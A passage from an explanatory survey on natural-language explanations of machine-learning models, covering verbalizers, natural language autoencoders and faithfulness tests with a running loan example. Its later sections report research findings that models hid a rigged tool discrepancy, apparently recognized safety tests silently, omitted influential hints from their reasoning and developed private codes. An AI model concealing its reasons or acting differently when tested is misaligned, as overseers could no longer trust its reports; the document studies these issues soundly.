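GPT-3.5's paragraphs got the highest ratings throughout, although on the news articles they led to slightly fewer correct guesses than the heatmaps and templates did. Even without an explanation, people can guess that a classifier will call a glowing film review positive. The study doesn't report how often participants guessed correctly without one, so it can't show how much any of the four explanations helped.

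The paragraphs also misreported the scores. A negative score means that a word counted against the predicted label. For reviews, GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly only 72.5% of the time. The errors often came from confusing a negative score with negative sentiment. One paragraph turned "good premise" into "bad premise". Another, about a business article, named "group" and "growth" as important words, although they had two of the lowest scores. The paragraphs also cast doubt on the label for 55% of the reviews that BERT had misclassified. The scores don't show whether a label is right, so this doubt came from GPT-3.5's interpretation of the review itself, though it may still be useful to a reader.

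As a further check, the researchers trained another language model to reproduce BERT's labels from the explanations alone. It matched BERT's label for 92% of the news articles when given the template explanations and 69% when given GPT-3.5's paragraphs. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers had deleted the label and similar words from GPT-3.5's text to stop participants from copying the answer.

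A current language model would probably copy numbers more reliably than GPT-3.5 did. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that rewriting can also leave out parts of an attribution, read too much into it or add invented causal claims. They recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step. For Model A, a program could easily check that the rewritten text contained the numbers 20, 20 and 5. It would have more trouble detecting an added remark that the applicant "has struggled to manage her repayments," a guess based on one late payment.

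### Generators trained on human explanations

Before large language models, researchers often trained a neural network on examples to generate explanations. People wrote sentences about thousands of cases, and the network learned to produce similar sentences for new ones. The network received the case and usually the decision.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, used photographs of 200 bird species. Their generator received a classifier's image features and predicted species, and wrote that the bird belonged to that species because it had, for example, a yellow body and a black cheek patch. It learned from descriptions people had written of the birds, and a further training signal rewarded sentences from which another network could recognize the species. The text therefore had to fit the picture and distinguish the species from others, but it could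 mention the cheek patch even if the classifier had not used it. The researchers acknowledged this by calling their sentences justifications rather than introspective explanations of how the network reached its output.

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) explained actions instead of labels. People played Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river, and said aloud why they made each move. A network learned to translate the state of the game and a move into such an explanation, then supplied explanations for a program that had learned to play on its own. In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the generator could write short explanations about the frog's immediate surroundings or longer ones about the whole board. In both papers, the explanation gives the reason a person might have had for the move, and it would be the same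 if the program had made that move for a different reason.

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One version of their system chose a label and then wrote an explanation. Another wrote the explanation first and chose the label from that text alone, and was somewhat less accurate. In the second version the explanation therefore determines the label, but how the system arrived at the explanation remains unexplained.

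Earlier explanation generators needed a new collection of human explanations for each task, which Feldhus and colleagues describe as costly to obtain. Large language models have largely replaced these generators because they can explain an answer on request, in almost any subject, without one.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose the lender replaced Model A with a language model that read the application and replied "Refuse." If a loan officer then asked why, the model would generate its explanation from the application, its answer and the question. The answer would already be fixed, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it.

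Developers can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The reasoning then becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so it can affect the decision. But it may have no effect, because the application is still in the input and the model could work out the answer from that alone.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that either kind of self-explanation describes the real process. A language model produces its explanation in the same way as its answer, without a record of how it computed that answer. Asking for an explanation can change the decision, since studies have found that it altered accuracy. Models also tend to agree with their users, so their explanations may give the reasons the user seems to expect. Repeated runs on the same input can also produce different explanations.

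The first of these reasons is somewhat overstated. When a model of the usual design writes an explanation, it can draw on intermediate results from processing the application as well as the words. But ordinary training rewards text that resembles human writing or that people rate highly, and an accurate report of those results may do neither.

A chatbot that explains Model A's refusals would have even less information. If it received only the applicant's file and the word "refused," it would write the same explanation whether Model A had based the refusal on late payment and high debt together or on high debt alone. Its explanation would not strictly be a self-explanation, because the chatbot didn't make the decision.

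Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh. A doctor might ask a language model for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, then decide without assuming that the text shows how the model works. This is sensible for a doctor, who can examine the patient, but it doesn't help the refused applicant, who needs to know what the lender's model did.

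### Descriptions of a network's internal numbers

As a neural network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Some recent systems feed activations to a second language model, which describes them in words or answers questions about them. This model, the verbalizer, usually starts as a copy of the one it describes. It receives an instruction and the activations but not the original text, so anything it gets right must come from the activations, its general knowledge or chance.

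A verbalizer can pass some tests by recovering the input text from a model's activations and adding facts it already knows, without revealing anything about how the model used the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated tests from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for the country's name. A trained verbalizer for the model Llama 3 answered 64% of the questions correctly, as did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the original text. With another model, Ministral, the text-only copy did better, at 68% against 61%. Llama 3 could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations and answer most kinds of question about as well from the reconstruction.

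It is fairer to test verbalizers on information that appears nowhere in the text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million questions about activations, all with known answers. The questions covered a conversation's hidden instructions, whether a statement was true, and which words came just before or after. The researchers then tested the verbalizer on 20 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier technique for examining activations did so 4% of the time. In another test, three open models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favorite foods. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the verbalizers got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies.

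Because the researchers knew the secrets in advance, these results are good evidence that verbalizers can read something from activations. But most of the answers were wrong, so any single answer is unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues note that their verbalizers were not trained to express uncertainty and often answered even when they had little information.

Another approach trains a model to produce explanations, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied features, which are directions in a network's activations that respond to a particular kind of input. If a feature responds to "Tokyo," "NYC" and "Paris," a good description is "city names." After training, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched existing labels,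 compared with 58.5 for reusing the label of the most similar training feature. The labels came from an automated method, so a model trained on them may reproduce their mistakes.

The same study found that a model generally explained itself better than other models, including a larger one, explained it. The study calls this advantage privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results follow from the architecture and are not evidence of introspection, because a model already works with numbers in its own format, while any other model has to learn to convert them. One result from the first study fits this reading. On complete activations, the larger model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two formats, but stayed below the smaller model's 49.7.

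#### Natural language autoencoders

All the verbalizers so far learned from questions or labels with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't need them. They worked mainly on Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them. Their system has two parts:

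1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

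A score of 0 means that reconstruction from the text is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The Claude systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, let alone true. To keep it in English, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by a Claude model, then penalized the verbalizer when its output departed from that style. Separate checks were needed to determine whether the descriptions meant what they seemed to mean.

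In one of these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it." The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere, such as "carrots" to "cheese." They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which suggests that the description was related to what Claude was about to write.

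Another check used the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the response.

In a third case, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this. Someone who read only Claude's reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

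The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. For the Claude systems, they found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined the four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the model. For a sentence that stated a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names.

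These percentages may overstate the problem. An activation can encode a prediction of what comes next, and an accurate description of that prediction would count as unsupported if the original text didn't mention it. The descriptions were also informative enough that another language model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But someone who relies on a single description for a particular fact, as a loan officer might, would often be misled.

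#### Identification and description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. Good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the text may still describe that activation falsely.

Model A, for example, distinguishes eight kinds of applicant, so training could produce eight sentences, one for each. The sentence for the refused applicant might be "Her income is too low," even though Model A has no data on income. From that sentence, the reconstructor would still recover a late payment, high debt and short tenure every time, and the fraction of variance explained would be 1.

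Experiments suggest this can happen in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors together in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. The models consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the system did.

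Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information didn't depend on the exact choice or order of words. But these tests wouldn't detect a code made of whole false statements. A false statement such as "Her income is too low" keeps its meaning when translated, so a reconstructor that reads French could still use it.

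Edits like the one to the couplet are stronger evidence because they test a description against what the model does next. Šekrst and Geld accept intervention as the best available standard but warn against overinterpreting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude recognized a safety test even when its replies gave no sign of it. When they made the test prompts more realistic, these descriptions tended to become less common. Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state was tracking the difference, but point out that it might represent an artificial writing style or a familiar test format instead of a belief about being tested.

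## What sentences, heatmaps and scores can each express

A heatmap over a photograph can mark the exact pixels that raised a category's score, but it can't mark an object that is missing from the photograph. A sentence can mention the missing object in a few words, though describing the pixels in writing would take pages. This table compares how well each form expresses different kinds of content, assuming that each explanation is accurate.

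| Content | Sentences | Saliency map | Feature attributions | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the input | roughly | precisely | by word or named field | no |
| Size of influence | a few figures, or vague words | approximately, by shade | exactly, under the method's own rule | on average |
| Direction of influence | yes | only if the colors show signs | yes, if the method keeps signs | in some plots |
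| Combination of factors | yes | no | only with extra scores for combinations | rarely |
| Something absent | yes | not in the usual form | if the absent thing has its own field | no |
| Relation between parts | yes | no | only if someone defines the relation as a feature | no |
| General rule | yes, if the rule is short | no | no | in part |
| Contrast with another case | yes | only through the baseline | only through the baseline | between groups |
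| Uncertainty | in words or a quoted figure | no | indirectly, if the output is a probability | yes |
| What the model took a feature to mean | yes | no | no | no |

Sentences do well in most rows partly because they can quote the other forms. For example, the sentence "The classifier was 66.5% confident" takes its figure from a statistical summary. Without that figure, a writer has only words such as "probably," and the reader must guess what number they stand for. Sentences have a more basic advantage when the content doesn't fit into one number per feature, as a second lender's scoring formula shows.

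### Two models with identical attributions

Suppose a competing lender looks at the same three facts, late payment (L), high debt (D) and short tenure (T), and has the same pass mark of 60, but uses this formula:

Score = 80 − 20L − 20D − 5T

From here on, "Model B" refers to this model, not the income-only one from the discussion of attributions. It has no extra penalty for the combination of late payment and high debt, but it deducts more points for each than Model A does. The applicant with all three marks scores 80 − 20 − 20 − 5 = 35, the same as under Model A, and both lenders refuse the application.

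Both models also give her the same Shapley values. Compared with a clean file, Model B takes off 20 points for late payment, 20 for high debt and 5 for short tenure, whatever order the marks are added in. Model A has the same three values because the Shapley calculation splits its joint penalty equally. Integrated gradients also match, and a saliency map drawn from these numbers would have the same shades for both models. But the models respond differently when her file changes.

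| Change to her application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35, refused | 35, refused |
| No late payment | 65, approved | 55, refused |
| No high debt | 65, approved | 55, refused |
| Longer job tenure | 40, refused | 40, refused |
| No late payment and longer job tenure | 70, approved | 60, approved |

This example shows that the attributions leave something out. If the applicant asks whether she would have got the loan without the late payment, the correct answer is yes for Model A and no for Model B. But someone who knows only her facts, her score and her Shapley values has the same information about both models, so they must give the same answer for both, however skilled they are at reading attributions.

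A single sentence can show how the two models differ. For Model A, it would be "Without the late payment, the score would have been 65 and the lender would have approved the loan." For Model B, it would be "Without the late payment, the score would have been 55 and the lender would still have refused." A sentence can also state each model's general rule. Under Model A, the lender refuses everyone with both a late payment and high debt, while under Model B it refuses everyone with at least two of the three marks. The difference matters to the applicant because a longer time in her job can't change the decision under Model A but could help her under Model B.

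The sentence works because of its content, so a table with the figures 65 and 55 would work equally well. A sentence without that content, such as "The late payment and the high debt each subtracted 20 points", describes both models as poorly as the attributions do.

A different baseline can distinguish Models A and B, but it doesn't reveal the joint penalty. Measured against the average of all eight kinds of applicant, late payment gets −12.5 under Model A and −10 under Model B. However, the formula 90 − 25L − 25D − 5T, which has no joint penalty, gives the applicant the same score and attributions as Model A. Input gradients also distinguish the two models, with −30 for late payment under Model A and −20 under Model B. LIME with equal weights gives both models the same three coefficients. Its error is zero only for Model B, which would be a clue that facts interact in Model A but wouldn't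 show which ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem covers the same problem in far more flexible models, cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this kind of inference. The researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival result. In general, a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that a rule has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove the converse, that a feature can have different attributions in two models that respond identically when it changes.

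### Scores for combinations

Attribution methods can separate Models A and B if they score combinations as well as single features. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, start by giving every group of features its own score. For a group S, one version of the score is

μ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × f(R)

where the sum runs over every smaller group R inside S, and S itself, and f(R) is the change in the output when only the features in R are present. For a pair, this is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. An applicant with a late payment and high debt but longer tenure scores 40 under either model, which is 40 points below a clean file. The score for the pair is therefore

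- −40 + 10 + 10 = −20 under Model A;
- −40 + 20 + 20 = 0 under Model B.

The program can then answer questions written with "and" and "not" by adding up the scores of all groups that fit the question. For "late payment and not high debt," the total is −10 under Model A and −20 under Model B. For "not late payment," it is −15 and −25. Adding these last two totals to the clean file's 80 points gives 65 and 55, the scores the applicant would get without the late payment.

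In text, the method can show how words work together. Schnake and colleagues give the example "That was not bad," which a classifier labeled positive. An ordinary attribution method gave high scores to both "not" and "bad," so a reader might have thought that the classifier counted "bad" as a positive word. The scores for combinations showed that each word had little effect without the other, so most of the influence came from the pair.

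The researchers also had a program search for the formula that best matched all the group scores. They tried it on 36 sentences like "Strange it is, but delightfully so," in which the part after "but" carries the overall opinion. In 93.5% of cases the best formula required the absence of words from the first part, and in 83.9% it required words from the second. This suggested a general rule that the classifier mostly ignores what comes before "but." When they tested the rule by giving the classifier only the second part of 410 such sentences, its accuracy dropped from 84.63% to 84.39%. The small drop supports the rule, although a classifier could use the first part and still be as accurate without it.

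These formulas are close enough to sentences that a template could easily put them into words, but they are hard to find. A text of 20 words has more than a million groups, so the researchers searched only groups of up to four features, which leaves about 6,200. Their search would miss an effect that needs five words together. Even a lender that considered only pairs would have 435 scores for an application with 30 facts, and someone would still have to choose which ones to tell the applicant.

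### Absence and relations between parts

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of information that highlighting parts of an image can't fully convey. Highlighting can show that an eye mattered to a judgment about emotion, but not whether the eye was wide open or narrowed. It generally can't show that the absence of something mattered, such as the fact that a person isn't holding a weapon. If it marks a green block and a blue block, it doesn't show whether the green one had to be on top of the blue one or both just had to be present.

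Their example of a relation is a house with three windows side by side and a tower with three windows one above another. A heatmap could highlight the three windows in each picture without showing why the labels differ. The sentence "It is a house because the windows are next to each other" gives the reason. The relation worth mentioning depends on the alternative, because the position of the windows helps to tell a house from a tower but might not help to tell a house from a barn.

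Rabold and colleagues built a program that finds such relations by experiment. LIME first picks the most important patches of the picture. The program then swaps patches two at a time and checks whether the network still gives the same label. Aleph, a system that learns logical rules from examples, then looks for a rule that fits the versions that kept the label and none that lost it. In one test, the network had learned to recognize pictures with a green square to the left of a blue one. Aleph recovered exactly that rule from seven versions of a single picture. However, the pictures were artificial, and the researchers had supplied a list of possible relations, such as "left of" and "on," in advance. That list might not include the right relation for a photograph of a street.

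Heatmaps have difficulty showing that a feature is absent, even when the network relies heavily on its absence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, explain that a network may recognize an Irish setter partly because it detects no snout of another breed. An ordinary saliency map of the setter can't show this, because the image contains no such snout to color. They therefore compute the attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs. If another breed's snout gets a negative score there, its absence probably helps the network recognize setters. They warn that a negative score alone is not proof, because attributions can be noisy.

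One study tested whether networks use the absence of a feature by examining individual units near the end of several image classifiers. For each unit, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In one network, patches of the kind that activated a unit least reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches reduced it only to 2.68, so most of the drop can't be explained by the photograph simply being altered.

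A network can treat the absence of a feature as evidence, and developers who overlook this may leave errors uncorrected. In an experiment with pictures of skin lesions, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on data in which every benign lesion appeared with a colored patch and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that penalized a network for relying on the patch when it predicted "benign." When they put patches next to malignant lesions, the corrected network recognized only 17% of those lesions. It had stopped treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion but still treated a missing patch as a sign of a malignant one. Penalizing this as well raised the figure to only 43%. An ordinary heatmap of a malignant lesion would have had no patch to highlight, whereas the sentence "The network called this lesion malignant partly because there was no colored patch" would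 have described the fault.

Absence is easier to express in a table of facts, where "no late payment" is an entry like any other. When a clean file is compared with the average of all eight kinds of applicant, Model A's Shapley value for having no late payment is +7.5. Absence is harder to express if the lender's model reads free text, because an applicant's letter contains no words for the things she didn't mention.

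### What the reader has to guess

A heatmap that highlights a road sign doesn't show whether the software read the sign correctly. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that readers fill such gaps with assumptions, often by imagining what they themselves would have made of the sign. Drawing on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behavior, they distinguish four parts of a full explanation:

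- a cause in the input, which affected how the system represented its situation;
- the internal representation, or what the system took part of the input to be;
- an external cause, which affected the outcome without changing that representation;
- a contrast case, in which one of the causes is different.

Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers the camera, so the software reads a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h limit and drives at 50. A hidden bump then throws the car off the road. The sign, the camera and the debris are causes in the input, and "the limit is 50" is the internal representation. The bump is an external cause because the software would have misread the sign without it. A contrast case might be imaginary ("With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly") or real ("Last week, with a clean camera, it drove this road at 20 km/h and nothing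 happened").

A heatmap over the camera image might correctly highlight the sign and nothing else. An engineer could then wrongly assume that the software had represented the limit correctly internally but not acted on it, and look for the fault in the speed control.

The same gap appears in text. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican." The classifier may have treated the word as a nationality, comparable to "Indian," or as a kind of food, comparable to "fish." The highlighting fits both readings, so people who see it may make different predictions about how the classifier will label the next review.

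Some methods test whether a network's activations contain a concept that people recognize, such as whiskers, but do not show what in the input produced it. If a network labels a cat as a carnivore and the method reports "whiskers," most people would assume that the network had detected the cat's whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues point out that it might have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. It would then also label other animals standing in grass as carnivores, which nobody would have reason to expect from the explanation.

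Generated sentences often have this gap too. A text generator trained on human explanations might write "because it has whiskers," which doesn't identify what in the picture led to the network's decision. "Because it has stripes" leaves out the contrast case, so a reader can't tell whether spots would have led to the same decision. A "yes" for sentences in the table therefore means only that a sentence can express the content. A fuller explanation would be "The network mistook the grass in the lower left corner for whiskers, and without the grass it would not have labeled the animal a carnivore."

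For the refused applicant, the internal representation could matter more than any score. Suppose Model A gets its three facts from a program that reads scanned forms, and the program reads her debt of $3,000 as $30,000. The sentence "The system read your debt as $30,000" would help her find the mistake in a way that the attribution of −20 for high debt would not, even though the attribution would accurately describe Model A.

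Nearly every method leaves out external causes because it explains only the model. If the lender had refused every applicant that week because it had run out of money to lend, no attribution for Model A would show it. Jacovi and colleagues accept this limit for software but note that a robot's behavior may depend on wear or water damage.

They identified possible misunderstandings by reasoning about imagined readers, and didn't measure how often real people make them. They also don't expect a single explanation to contain everything. A reader who can question the system can test a guess, for example by entering "Best Indian I've ever had!" and checking the result. This is often quicker than writing a complete explanation in advance, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter usually can't do it.

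### What sentences leave out

Sentences also lose information, including precise location. A Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells contains 196 values, each tied to a place in the picture. The sentence "The network relied on the lower left edge of the lesion" reduces these values to a rough region. A doctor who wanted to know whether that region included a hair or the edge of a ruler would need the map.

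Sentences also tend to omit the exact size of each factor's effect. "Mainly because of the late payment and the high debt" fits attributions of −20 for the late payment, −20 for the debt and −5 for short tenure, but it would fit −16, −16 and −13 about as well. In the second case, short tenure accounts for more than a quarter of the lost points, and the applicant might reasonably want to know that. A writer can put the numbers into the sentence, as a template does, but with 30 facts the sentence becomes a list that is harder to scan than a table.

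The third loss is completeness, and readers are less likely to notice it. Anyone can check Shapley values against their known total, but a sentence that names only two factors gives no sign of what it leaves out. If the model used 30 factors, the reader can't tell whether the other 28 had no effect, had a small effect or were left out to keep the sentence short.

Short rules avoid this loss when a model is simple enough. "It refuses everyone with at least two of the three marks" covers every decision by Model B. But this rule doesn't give the scores, and a model that combined 30 facts in irregular ways might have no short rule.

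Rabold and colleagues therefore combine the forms, using a picture to show locations and a verbal rule to state the relation between them, since each does its part better than the other could. In their picture of the house, letters mark the windows as A, B and C, and the rule beside it states that A is to the left of B and B to the left of C. They cite earlier psychological experiments in which people benefited from having both, but didn't test their own combination on readers.

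### How people read highlighted words

Heatmaps convey the size of each attribution only if people read the colors as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so any difference in ratings between kinds of word at the same shade came from the readers and not from a model.

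The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly follow the colors. But several other things also shifted their ratings:

- longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, after which the ratings fell;
- words in longer sentences got lower ratings;
- strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones;
- a word's rating depended on how its shade ranked among the others in the sentence;
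- ratings rose as the participants worked through the 150 sentences.

Participants' comments partly explain this. One participant rated a period only 3, even though it was shaded red, because they saw no reason why a period would matter to the model. Readers like this one rely partly on their own sense of what matters instead of the shading, so they misjudge the model if it does rely on punctuation.

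Two further studies tested whether the results held in other settings. In one, 25 German speakers saw German sentences and were told that the model checked facts. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews, with shades computed by integrated gradients instead of chosen at random. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length and the order of presentation mattered in the two studies with random shades, while a word's rank within its sentence mattered in the two English studies. Capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role had an effect only in the German study. The effect of word length is therefore well supported, but the effects found in only one study need to be tested again.

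On Model A's printed application, "payment" and "debt" might have the same shade of red because late payment and high debt have the same attribution. A loan officer could still think the late payment mattered more because the word "payment" is longer, so it has more red behind it.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. Bar charts, which gave every word a bar of the same width, removed the effect of word length but left most of the other effects, including that of rank. Adjusting the shades to offset the expected errors removed the drift over time but produced a new distortion related to word length. A lender with only three attributions could print the numbers instead, though the study didn't test whether people read numbers more accurately than colors or bars.

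## Whether the words match what the model does

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers test the model's explanation against its behavior, mostly in two ways. A mention test changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change if and only if it altered the output. A simulatability test gives the explanation to a person or another model and measures how much it improves their predictions of the original model's answers to other inputs. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other.

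### Inserted words

Suppose the lender has a language model read each applicant's letter and decide on the loan. The model approves an applicant whose letter includes the sentence "I moved to a new apartment in May." A tester then adds only the word "hastily," making the sentence "I hastily moved to a new apartment in May," and the model refuses the loan. The added word changed the decision, so a faithful explanation of the refusal should mention it.

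Atanasova and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Siegel, Heess and colleagues ran it on 75 language models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). In one example, the model Qwen2.5-72B read about a man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building," it gave 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish."

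The original test looks only at inserted words that changed the decision and reports the share that the explanations mention. Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, one at a time, with these results:

| Inserted word | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The original score is 15/20, or 75%. But a model could score 100% by copying the whole letter into every explanation. It would then mention all 20 words that mattered without showing the reader which ones they were.

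Siegel and colleagues therefore use a score that also counts the bottom row. Their Phi-CCT is the correlation between two yes/no facts: whether the word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. If a and b are the two numbers in the top row and c and d the two in the bottom row,

Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the table, this gives

(15 × 50 − 5 × 30) / √(20 × 80 × 45 × 55) = 600 / 1,990 ≈ 0.30

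A score of 1 means that the explanations mention a word exactly when it mattered, and 0 means that the mentions are unrelated to which words mattered. If explanations mentioned half of all words at random, they would include 10 of the 20 that mattered and 40 of the 80 that didn't, so the top of the fraction would be 10 × 40 − 10 × 40 = 0. Explanations that copy the whole letter leave the "not mentioned" column empty, and testers score that as 0 too.

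The correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on the share of inserted words that change the decision. In the table, the explanations mention 75% of the words that changed the decision and 37.5% of the words that didn't. At these rates, the correlation would be 0.38 if half of the inserted words changed the decision, but only 0.09 if 1.4% did, which was the actual share for one model on one of the study's datasets. Two models with equally informative explanations could therefore get very different scores.

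To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues propose another score that uses only the two rates. They ask for explanations of different lengths, plot the two rates for each length and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means no information, and 1 is perfect. The single pair of rates in the table would give (1 + 0.75 − 0.375)/2, or about 0.69.

The 75 models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers inserted 20,000 words into each of three sets of common-sense problems. Within each family of models, the larger ones gave more faithful explanations, and every faithfulness score improved as models got better at solving the problems. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold where people would object to the true reason for an answer, because common-sense problems give a model little incentive to conceal its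 reasons.

The test also relies on a program that looks for the inserted word or another form of it. The program would miss a paraphrase of "hastily" such as "The applicant moved in a rush," but it would count "The word 'hastily' made no difference" as a mention, even though that is the opposite of the correct explanation.

### Hints at the answer

Another kind of mention test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 and, according to Siegel and colleagues, found cases where explanations systematically misrepresented the reasons for an answer.

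Chen and colleagues (2025) used hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to test reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. According to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that this training was associated with better results on other measures of faithfulness but often made models less likely to mention the hint. Similarly, in lending, a note in the file that the branch manager favors an applicant could affect the decision without appearing in the explanation.

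These tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, so they don't penalize a model for mentioning every hint it sees. They also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves few cases to examine. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

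Some researchers instead edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, a property Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text correctly describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, because it can't have influenced the answer.

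### Asking a model what would reverse its answer

A counterfactual is easier to check than a general explanation because a tester can try it. The tester asks the model for a decision, then asks for the smallest change to the input that would reverse it, and submits the changed input as a new case. If the decision stays the same, the model's description of its own behavior was wrong.

For the applicant whom Model A refused, "She would have got the loan with a longer time in her job" fails this test, because her score would be 40. "She would have got it without the late payment" passes, because her score would be 65. "She would have got it with no late payment, low debt and a longer time in her job" also passes, but it lists more changes than she needs. Testers therefore also measure the size of the change.

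*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of such explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, cite several later studies that also raised doubts, including a 2025 paper titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Their own study is more encouraging about large models. They tested ten models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that reversed the model's decision rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as relevant.

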